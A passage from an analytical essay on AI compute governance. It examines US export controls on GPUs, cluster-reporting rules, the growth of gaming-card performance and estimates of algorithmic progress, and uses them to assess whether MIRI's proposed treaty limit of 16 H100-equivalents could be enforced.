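The allowance was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments about the rule's effects. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. This removed the worldwide license requirement, so the small-quantity exception no longer serves a purpose.

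### Reporting clusters in the United States

Export rules do not limit what Americans may own. An American can buy a thousand RTX 5090s, with a combined TPP equal to about 420 H100s, and keep them in a warehouse without telling BIS. The federal government briefly had a rule about owning large clusters, but it came from an executive order unrelated to exports.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two weeks after BIS announced the rule that affected the RTX 4090. The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second for machines in one data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order didn't specify a number format, so the threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits. At 16 bits,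 it equals about 480,000 RTX 5090s.

The order also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A cluster at the hardware limit, running at half its peak speed, would take 23 days to perform that many operations. The two limits are therefore fairly consistent with each other, as MIRI's are, but they are much higher than MIRI's, and the order only required reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

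No gaming café or university laboratory came close to 10^20 operations per second, so the order provides little evidence about how a low allowance would work. It does show that a US government was willing to require reports from people who merely possessed computing hardware. A treaty would have to extend that requirement to clusters several thousand times smaller.

### The rule of November 2026

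Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Because the chips stayed outside China, renting them did not legally count as exporting them there.

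The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It requires an exporter to get a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if the data center's customers have an ultimate parent company based there.

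"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals 758 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. This threshold is the closest the rule comes to a small-quantity exemption, but it covers only access to computing power through a data center, so shipping that many H100s to China still requires a license.

BIS's summary of the rule mentions an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, but none for consumer hardware. Gamers have little need for one, because the rule applies to data centers and covers the same categories of chip as the 2023 restrictions, which leave out gaming cards below 4,800. A cloud-gaming company with 2,000 RTX 5090s could still be affected if it used them to supply a Chinese publisher, because those cards exceed that threshold.

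The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for smugglers to divert chips. The RTX 5090 has a high enough TPP to be covered, but the RTX 5080 does not. How easily shops in São Paulo can stock the 5090 will depend on whether they can use an exception for consumer chips.

BIS counts several data centers together if their operator links them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. This is a better test than MIRI's, which can treat PCs as one cluster just because they are in the same building. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any operator exceeding the threshold. To train a single large model, the company would then have to coordinate the work over slow connections.

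(The rule also uses a confusing term. Federal documents now call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", after an executive order changed the terminology, so BIS refers to ordinary AI chips as advanced SI semiconductors. A treaty against superintelligence would need to define the word very carefully.)

### What a treaty could learn from the export rules

Aguirre's hardware limit covers only clusters with fast connections. BIS abandoned its own connection-speed test after a year, because NVIDIA had quickly sold versions of the same processors with slower connections. If Aguirre's limit became law, data-center companies would have the same incentive to connect their chips just slowly enough to avoid it.

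A limit on total computing power is much harder to avoid by redesigning chips. Each RTX 5090 D counts as 0.3 of an H100 toward MIRI's limit, so a buyer who chose it over the RTX 5090 could have more cards but not more total TPP. Exceeding the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would take 54 RTX 5090 Ds or 38 RTX 5090s. For the V2, 54 cards would also be enough to exceed MIRI's memory limit. But if officials applied MIRI's minimum for monitoring sales, one H100-equivalent, to each chip, manufacturers would have good reason to sell cards just below it.

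NVIDIA cut the RTX 5090's AI speed by 29 percent and later cut its memory by a quarter, which reduced performance in demanding games by about 5 percent. A treaty could require similar cuts for all gaming cards. That might be acceptable, since gamers would keep nearly all of the performance they paid for, while a hidden cluster of the cards would be less useful for AI.

A restriction at the level NVIDIA chose would gain little. A violator whose cards were 29 percent slower would need 1.4 times as long to finish a training run. If training methods improved threefold each year, they would make up the difference in less than four months. Governments could demand a larger cut, but games also use the Tensor Cores, for example to sharpen images, so gamers would notice a large enough cut. Owners might also remove the restriction. In 2021 NVIDIA began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they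 detected cryptocurrency mining, and by 2022 miners had software that restored the cards' full speed.

The 4,800 line also shows how quickly a fixed number can become outdated. It was just below the best data-center chip of 2020, and NVIDIA's top gaming card passed it in 2022. The cheaper RTX 5080 now reaches three-quarters of it. BIS has not raised the line for gaming cards, but it has become more willing to license much faster data-center chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows case-by-case review of exports of NVIDIA's H200 to China, which BIS previously presumed it would refuse. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100, has more memory, and has more than three times the TPP at which a gaming card becomes restricted.

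There may be good commercial or diplomatic reasons for that decision, but it had little to do with how much computing power is dangerous. A treaty's limits would come under similar pressure, though under MIRI's draft either the United States or China could veto a lasting change. A treaty could copy the January rule's requirement that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips to confirm their performance, so that officials don't have to rely on the manufacturer's figures.

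An outdated threshold would do more harm in a treaty than in export law. Export controls apply to shipments, so Chinese gamers who already owned an RTX 4090 could keep it when BIS restricted the card. If a treaty lowered its limit on possession, people who had bought their hardware legally could immediately be in violation. They would need notice and a way to comply, such as registering or selling the equipment.

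However, advance notice gives buyers time to stockpile. When companies asked for longer delays before new rules took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. Stockpiling would be less of a problem under a limit on possession, because chips bought during the notice period would still count once the limit applied. Buyers could hide them, but that would be illegal, unlike stocking up before an export rule takes effect.

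Export law provides much less evidence about whether governments could find those hidden chips. BIS can concentrate on manufacturers, distributors and data-center operators, which have records and want to keep doing business with American companies. It does not have to search US homes for hardware that people already own. It can also count its controls as a success if they make Chinese AI development slower and more expensive, even when smugglers get some chips through. MIRI's treaty needs a higher standard because MIRI believes one successful project anywhere could cause a catastrophe.

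## How fast consumer hardware approaches the limits

A gaming card exceeded the export-control threshold of 4,800 in the same month that BIS set it. Gaming cards are much further from the limits in the pause proposals. The strictest of these is eight H100s, and an RTX 5090 equals at most 0.42 of an H100. If gaming cards keep improving, a single card will eventually exceed any fixed limit, and the date depends mostly on how long their speed takes to double.

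### Top gaming cards since 2018

The table shows the fastest gaming card at the launch of each generation since 2018, when NVIDIA first put Tensor Cores in its gaming cards. The figures for the last three cards come from NVIDIA's paper on the RTX 50 series, and those for the RTX 2080 Ti come from NVIDIA's 2018 specifications for its own version of the card. The launch price of the RTX 5090 comes from The FPS Review. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparsity.

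| Card | Released | 16-bit training speed | Highest TPP | H100-equivalents, by speed and by TPP | Memory | Power | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 56.9 | 1,821 | 0.06 / 0.12 | 11 GB | 260 W | $1,199 |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 71.2 | 2,278 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 24 GB | 350 W | $1,499 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 165.2 | 5,284 | 0.17 / 0.33 | 24 GB | 450 W | $1,599 |
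| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 209.5 | 6,704 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 32 GB | 575 W | $1,999 |

The 16-bit training speed rose 3.7-fold in 6.3 years, or 23 percent a year, which doubles it every 3.4 years. TPP grew at the same rate because each card's highest TPP is 32 times its training speed.

This trend is based on only four cards. A line fitted through all four, instead of just the first and last, gives a doubling time of 3.1 years. Most of the growth came with the RTX 4090, which was 2.3 times as fast as the RTX 3090. The other two new cards were each only about a quarter faster than their predecessors.

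Advertised speeds have grown much faster than this. The RTX 5090 in 4-bit floating point, a format the RTX 2080 Ti lacked, is 29 times as fast as the older card in 16-bit training, which implies a doubling every 1.3 years. The better card accounts for a factor of only 3.7, and the change of format accounts for the other factor of eight. NVIDIA's advertised figures also include sparsity, which shortens the doubling time to 1.1 years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* compared the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 in the same 8-bit format and found a gain of 27 percent, although the advertised figure had risen 2.5-fold.

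The doubling time also depends on the starting year. NVIDIA's top gaming card of early 2017, the GTX 1080 Ti, had no Tensor Cores and reached about 11 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits. A trend that starts there has a doubling time of under two years because it includes the one-time gain from adding circuits built for AI. Nothing in the record since 2018 rules out another jump from a new kind of circuit, so 3.4 years is a reasonable central estimate but a poor upper limit on how fast cards could improve.

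### Comparison with data-center chips

Growth estimates for AI hardware in general are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that speed in a fixed number format doubled every 2.3 years across 47 AI chips. Switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores gave a further tenfold gain. Epoch AI's later data, including chips from 2025, show the same doubling time for 16-bit speed, or growth of 36 percent a year.

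NVIDIA's data-center chips have improved faster still. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate that the chips' 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years, or grows about 62 percent a year. Their figure is higher than Epoch AI's partly because they count Tensor Cores as part of the trend, while Epoch AI treats them as a separate gain. They also study only one company's leading products, which leaves out rarely used chips that lower the average.

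The fastest estimate in circulation is "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, which holds that GPU speed doubles about every 1.08 years, according to Epoch AI's study of GPU prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues are sceptical of it because it compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. They also think it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter, which is hard to dispute, since a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit.

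The rate for data-center chips doesn't reliably predict the rate for gaming cards, which have to fit a household's budget and power supply. A company that sells a chip for tens of thousands of dollars can use expensive memory and join two large pieces of silicon into one processor, as NVIDIA has done since 2024. The calculations below use 2.5 years, which is close to Epoch AI's trend, and 3.4 years, which is based on the gaming cards' own record.

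### Shortages and delays in 2025 and 2026

Top gaming cards did not get faster for almost two years after January 2025, as the RTX 5090 remained the flagship. Including that period raises the doubling time of their speed since 2018 to 4.4 years.

The immediate cause is a shortage of memory. AI data centers are buying so much of it that little remains for other products, including gaming cards, which use GDDR7 memory. Many people had expected NVIDIA to release "Super" versions of the RTX 50 cards with more memory. According to Silva's *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs reportedly delayed due to GDDR7 pricing*, NVIDIA's partners already have the processors, but the 3 GB memory modules are too scarce and expensive.

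Graphics card prices have risen steeply. The RTX 5090 once sold for less than $2,000, but by November 15, 2026, the cheapest one at the American retailer Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of 10 countries, found that prices had risen 35 percent in three months. Even the entry-level RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in the United States in one month.

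At $6,599, an RTX 5090 provides a third less 16-bit training speed per dollar than the RTX 2080 Ti did at its 2018 launch price, without adjusting for inflation. In Epoch AI's historical trend, speed per dollar for top GPUs doubled every 2.95 years. Exceeding MIRI's limit would take 76 RTX 5090s, measured by 16-bit speed. They would now cost about $500,000, roughly what 16 H100s cost in 2025, compared with $152,000 at the RTX 5090's launch price.

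TechSpot thinks the RTX 5080 is now effectively NVIDIA's top gaming option, because the RTX 5090 is so hard to afford. The RTX 5080's 16-bit training speed is a third lower than the 2022 RTX 4090's. The hardware that most buyers of expensive gaming cards can afford has therefore moved further from the limits.

NVIDIA has little financial reason to rush out faster consumer hardware. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue. Gaming and everything else made up the other 7 percent. Still, Lilly reported that NVIDIA denied rumors that it would drop the RTX 5090 to make more data-center products.

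The dates for the next generation, the RTX 60 series, come from leaks. TechSpot's *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive* describes two well-known leakers who expect it in 2028. One of them had previously predicted the second half of 2027. A launch in the second half of 2028 would come 41 to 47 months after the previous generation's launch, compared with an average gap of about 26 months. On November 26, TecStudio's *GeForce RTX 60 da Nvidia pode atrasar mais com prioridade para hardware* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the cards could be delayed further.

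A card released that late would need to be about twice as fast as the RTX 5090 to stay on the 3.4-year trend. This is possible, since the RTX 4090 more than doubled the speed of its predecessor. If the next card is only another 27 percent faster, the doubling time since 2018 will lengthen to about 4.5 years.

The memory shortage may outlast the next generation. The memory maker SK Hynix expects it to get worse in 2027 and continue until 2030, though the PC maker Acer expects prices to peak in mid-2027. The shortage delays the dates when gaming PCs would cross the limits, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the underlying improvements. NVIDIA is still improving its data-center chips, and it could bring several years of those improvements to gaming cards at once when memory becomes cheap again.

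### Years until one card reaches a limit

If a card's speed doubles every d years, the time until a single card reaches a limit of L H100-equivalents is

years = d × log2(L ÷ c)

where c is the H100-equivalent of today's card. The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. For the RTX 5090, c is 0.42 by highest TPP and 0.21 by 16-bit training speed. Reaching 16 H100-equivalents from 0.42 takes 5.25 doublings, or 13 years at 2.5 years each.

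The memory column uses the same formula with the RTX 5090's 32 GB and the H100's 80 GB. The memory of top consumer cards rose from 11 GB to 32 GB in 6.3 years, doubling every 4.1 years. Epoch AI found nearly the same doubling time, four years, for AI chips in general.

| Limit in H100-equivalents | c = 0.42, d = 2.5 | c = 0.21, d = 2.5 | c = 0.42, d = 3.4 | c = 0.21, d = 3.4 | Same number of H100s' memory, d = 4.1 |
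|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MIRI's minimum for monitoring sales) | 3 years | 6 years | 4 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| 8 (the book) | 11 | 13 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| 16 (MIRI's draft) | 13 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
| 100 (*A Narrow Path*) | 20 | 22 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| 1,000 (*Keep the Future Human*) | 28 | 31 | 38 | 42 | 46 |

If NVIDIA makes up for the delay, the projection should start from the release of the RTX 5090, and in the fastest case a gaming card would equal an H100 in early 2028. If NVIDIA doesn't, the projection should start from late 2026, and the fastest case would be early 2030. Because cards are released in generations, the first gaming card to equal an H100 would arrive at the first launch after the calculated date.

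The choice between 0.42 and 0.21 moves every date by one doubling time, or 2.5 to 3.4 years, because one number is twice the other. A treaty that didn't specify a number format would leave the crossing dates uncertain by that much, even if everyone agreed on how fast chips will improve. The doubling time matters more for the higher limits. Using 3.4 years instead of 2.5 delays the date for one H100 by only a year or two, but the date for 1,000 H100s by about a decade.

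If gaming cards improved as fast as NVIDIA's data-center chips have, doubling every 1.43 years, one card would reach MIRI's limit in 7.5 to 9 years. This would probably require NVIDIA to sell gamers data-center technology at gaming prices, which it currently has strong incentives not to do.

#### Several cards and cheaper cards

People with more than one card reach the limit sooner. For n cards, the formula uses n × c in place of c, so each doubling of the number of cards brings the date forward by one doubling time. A workstation with four of the top cards of the day would pass 16 H100-equivalents after about 8 years at the 2.5-year rate, or 11 years at the 3.4-year rate. A gaming café with 20 RTX 5090s would be within the limit in MIRI's draft, at 8.5 H100-equivalents, but would exceed it after replacing them all with cards twice as fast.

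Most gamers don't buy the top card, so their PCs would reach the limits later. The RTX 5070 has less than a third of the RTX 5090's TPP, a gap of 1.8 doublings. If that gap persisted, mid-range cards would pass each limit about 4 years after the flagship at the faster rate and 6 years after at the slower one. People also keep their cards for years, so a limit of 16 would affect a few wealthy enthusiasts long before it made an average gaming PC illegal.

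Governments therefore wouldn't need to raise MIRI's limit for at least a decade if they only wanted to keep one gaming PC per person legal. Keeping small businesses' hardware legal would be much harder. Measured by highest TPP, it now takes 38 RTX 5090s to exceed the limit. If the performance of top cards doubles every 3.4 years, it will take only five of them in ten years. To keep the threshold at 38 cards, governments would have to raise the limit to about 120 H100-equivalents, and a violator with that much hardware could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three months instead of two years.

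#### Memory

In most of these cases, a single top card would reach MIRI's memory limit of 1,280 GB later than the speed limit. Today, it takes a similar number of RTX 5090s to exceed either limit (41 for memory). If both trends continued for ten years, it would take eight top cards to exceed the memory limit and five to exceed the speed limit.

Memory is harder to predict than speed, because the amount on a card is partly a commercial decision. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* notes that NVIDIA uses the same chip in the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB. NVIDIA could therefore already sell a gaming card with more memory than an H100. Tripling the RTX 5090's memory would skip about six and a half years of the trend. It would also let gamers run large AI models that now require a much more expensive professional card, which may be why NVIDIA hasn't done it.

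All four cards also do 16-bit training at half the speed they can reach when they add up results less accurately, a penalty that the H100 doesn't have. NVIDIA probably restricts gaming cards deliberately, to protect sales of its professional products, and could remove the restriction from a future generation. That would double the 16-bit training speed without any advance in chipmaking, although the highest TPP would stay the same.

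### What could slow the trend

#### Household power

More than half of the growth in speed since 2018, measured in doublings, came from using more electricity. Power use rose from 260 to 575 watts, doubling every 5.5 years, while speed per watt improved by only two-thirds over the period. The RTX 5090 is 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090 at 16 bits but uses 28 percent more power, so its speed per watt is no better.

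The power draw of graphics cards can't keep rising for long in an ordinary home. A standard American circuit supplies 1,800 watts, and electrical codes allow about 1,440 for equipment that runs for hours. If the rest of the PC needs 250 watts, that leaves almost 1,200 for the graphics card, or about as much as two RTX 5090s draw. On the current trend, a top card will reach that level around the end of 2030. It would also give off about as much heat as a small electric heater, which few gamers would want in summer. European circuits can supply more than twice as much power, but manufacturers are unlikely to design a card that can't run on an ordinary American circuit.

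After that, speed could grow only as fast as efficiency. If gaming cards' speed per watt kept doubling every 8.6 years, a single card would reach 16 H100-equivalents about 36 years after the launch of the RTX 5090, even by highest TPP, which is twice as long as the table suggests. But Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every two years. If gaming cards matched that rate after 2030, reaching 16 H100-equivalents would take about 13 years in total, and the power limit would hardly matter.

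Gaming cards have room to catch up in efficiency. The H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, almost four times as many as the RTX 5090. A gaming card that efficient would equal 0.8 of an H100 at the RTX 5090's present power. Reaching 16 H100-equivalents on a household circuit would take about 18 times the RTX 5090's TPP per watt, and reaching 1,000 would take more than 1,100 times. The last row of the crossing table therefore shows what steady doubling would imply and is not a reliable forecast.

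Household circuits limit ordinary owners, but a determined violator can rent a workshop with an industrial electricity supply. Such a slowdown would keep gaming PCs under the limits for longer but do little to stop someone from assembling a hidden cluster of them.

#### Chip size and manufacturing

The RTX 4090's large gain came mostly from better manufacturing. NVIDIA moved from a Samsung process to a more advanced one at TSMC, and raised the transistor count from 28 billion to 76 billion while making the chip slightly smaller. The RTX 5090 uses the same TSMC process as the RTX 4090, so its extra speed had to come mainly from a larger chip.

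Gaming chips have almost no room left to grow. The RTX 5090's chip covers 750 square millimeters, and current lithography machines can print at most about 858 in one piece. As Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, NVIDIA got around this limit in its data-center products by joining two chips with a fast connection. It could do the same for gaming cards, but they would cost more and need even more power. Otherwise, the next large gain has to come from a better manufacturing process, and gaming cards must compete for it with AI chips that bring in far more money.

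#### A treaty's effect on factories and demand

A treaty could slow progress in consumer hardware even if it didn't mention such hardware. Much of the recent progress in gaming cards came from technology that NVIDIA also developed for AI, and profits from data-center chips help pay for TSMC's newest factories. If governments restricted AI training and research on faster AI chips, investment in both the technology and the factories would probably fall.

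In the short run, the effect might be the opposite, because data centers would compete less for memory and factory space, and NVIDIA would have to look for customers elsewhere. Gamers could then get cheaper cards, more memory and the delayed Super versions. It is uncertain how much data center demand would fall, since MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, and running those for more than a billion users takes many chips.

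Governments could slow production if they wanted to. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and that there are few enough advanced chip factories for a treaty to halt production in the worst case. The same three companies make GDDR7, and TSMC makes NVIDIA's gaming chips, so inspectors already at the factories could count gaming products too.

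But MIRI's draft doesn't restrict sales of non-AI chips among member countries. If gaming cards counted as non-AI chips, nothing in the agreement would directly stop manufacturers from making them faster every few years and selling as many as people wanted. Scher and colleagues warn that hardware is more likely to spread the longer governments wait to adopt an agreement. Under this exemption, consumer hardware could keep spreading even after they adopted one, while the limit on what a person could keep unmonitored stayed at 16 H100-equivalents.

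## How more efficient training shrinks a safe allowance

Through faster hardware alone, gaming cards would take 13 years or more to reach MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Better training methods could close that gap in under three years by reducing the amount of hardware that is safe to leave unmonitored. In two years, 16 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP. If researchers learn to train equally good models with a third of the computation, the same chips can produce a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

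Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and usually express it as the factor by which the FLOP needed for a given ability falls each year. The name is slightly misleading, since much of the gain comes from better training data.

### How fast the required computation falls

MIRI's figure of threefold a year goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well the models predicted standard collections of text, using a scaling law from earlier research:

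L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each word of data count for more every year, and found the growth rates that best fitted the results. The computation needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

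This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a lot from post-training, especially by teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured abilities more directly. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

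C = k × log F + b

In this formula, k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could instead use that gain to reach the same capability with less computation, reducing the amount needed by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

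The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give fourfold progress a year, the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20-fold, and the full uncertainty range is from no progress to 50-fold. Other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the rate at about 3.5-fold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as guessing fourfold.

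The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement. Scher chose a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold. The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so neither summary is very reliable. Scher's best guess, which takes earlier studies into account, is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

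Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make such high rates easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

A commenter objected that two unusually inefficient models had inflated Scher's result. Scher removed both, which left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. But their forecasts for the following year were close, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall and the commenter's forecast implying about 13-fold.

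Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review whose author also worked on the 2024 study, gives a best guess for the rate of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2 and 50. The review calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". For example, the 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and dropping that assumption could change its result by almost a factor of ten.

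#### Catching up and getting there first

Scher's estimate is higher partly because it measures how quickly developers catch up with an ability that some model already has. They can catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. According to Epoch AI's review, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the computation. Distillation is much less useful for building a model better than any that exists.

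The right rate to assume for a pause therefore depends on what developers have built before it starts. If nobody has trained a dangerous model, a violator would have to be the first to do so, and the lower estimates are more appropriate. If somebody has, and violators can obtain the model or enough of its outputs, the authorities should plan for a rate closer to Scher's.

### Methods that work best at large scale

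Most of these estimates treat an improvement as equally useful in training runs of any size, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that halves the computation needed at about 10^15 FLOP but reduces it a thousandfold at 10^25. Someone with a small cluster would gain little from such a method.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by training small models with and without some of the main inventions of the previous decade. Most made little difference, and together the inventions reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, grew with the size of the training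 run. According to Epoch AI's review, the advantage was about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they treat as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain in efficiency of 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

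Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new methods have benefited large developers much more than small ones. But the clusters that these proposals would leave alone are not small by the study's standards. Sixteen H100s would pass 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in under ten days, and a single RTX 5090 would do so in two years. Their owners could therefore benefit from most of the gains that the study found.

The finding matters more for future progress. If much of the measured improvement came from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, violators with a fixed amount of hardware would not benefit from it. A cap on training would also make new methods harder to find, because researchers often can't tell whether an idea works at large scale until they try it there. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.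 If so, MIRI's cap on training would achieve some of what its ban on research is meant to achieve.

Relying on this result would be risky. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the conclusions about 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data or post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the result, that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because companies were rapidly adding computing power. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work below it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models with small budgets still catch up in the long run unless progress shared across the field stops completely.

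Epoch AI's review also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more plausible explanation than larger training runs, and a violator with a small cluster could use better data too.

### When the falling limit meets the gaming card

Suppose that 16 H100-equivalents is only just safe on the day a pause begins. To stop the best model that a violator could train from improving, the authorities would have to divide the limit by the rate of algorithmic progress every year. Meanwhile, the top gaming card starts at 0.42 H100-equivalents by highest TPP and doubles in speed every 2.5 years. The number of years until the two meet is

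t = ln(16 ÷ 0.42) ÷ (ln g + ln 2 ÷ 2.5)

where g is the factor by which the required computation falls each year. The last column of the table shows what happens if nobody lowers the limit. It gives the time until a two-year run on 16 H100s could match one of the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in required computation | Limit after one year (H100-equivalents) | Limit meets top gaming card | 16 H100s match a top 2025 run |
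|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold (assumed, under a research ban) | 13.3 | 8 years | 34 years |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 5.3 | 2.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 2.7 | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's review) | 1.6 | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold (Scher's best guess) | 0.8 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold (Scher's weighted average) | 0.3 | 10 months | 1.5 years |

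Small businesses would exceed the limit much sooner than gamers. If training efficiency tripled each year, a café with 20 RTX 5090s would be over the limit after seven months, even if it bought no new equipment. A workstation with four RTX PRO 6000 cards would be over it after 23 months. MIRI expects governments to need about two years to find all the clusters above the original limit of 16 H100 equivalents, and by then the limit would have fallen below two.

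The rate of algorithmic progress matters most in this calculation. If training efficiency triples each year, the safe allowance shrinks to the level of a gaming card in 2.6 years, or in 3.3 years if cards stop improving altogether. Measuring the card by its 16-bit training speed, which halves its starting value, delays that point by only six months.

If training efficiency improves 1.2-fold a year, the limit would fall to the level of a gaming card in eight years, mainly because cards are getting faster. If cards stopped improving, it would take 20 years. A successful research ban would therefore make it much more important to decide whether the restrictions on chip design cover gaming hardware.

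The least certain assumption is that 16 H100s are only just safe. If the danger now begins at 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, the authorities could safely start with a limit of 8,000 H100s. The safe limit would then fall to the computing power of the gaming card after about 7 years if training efficiency improves threefold a year, 5 years if it improves sixfold and 21 years if it improves 1.2-fold. At the historical rate, this 500-fold higher threshold delays the date by four and a half years, which is less time than a good research ban would gain.

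Nobody has measured progress under a ban, and 1.2-fold is only a guess at how much might continue under a fairly effective one. Holding progress to that rate would mean preventing five-sixths of the progress in the threefold estimate, or nine-tenths of that in the sixfold estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The calculation also leaves out violators who improve an existing open model instead of training a new one. Epoch AI's review cites single post-training techniques that improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A technique at the top of that range could make gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, perform on some tasks like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Too little public data exists to estimate how quickly such gains accumulate.

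### MIRI's ban on research

Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the historical trend continued. They don't want governments to monitor those computers, so they propose to stop the trend.

Article VIII of the draft would restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover methods for training across scattered sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Governments would supervise some of this research and prohibit the rest, which member countries could not fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities.

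That boundary would be hard to draw. A technique that halves the computing needed to train a protein model may do the same for a chatbot, and its inventor may not know this at the start. An international office would decide such cases and could change the categories. Researchers near the boundary would probably avoid some useful work for fear of crossing it.

#### Enforcement

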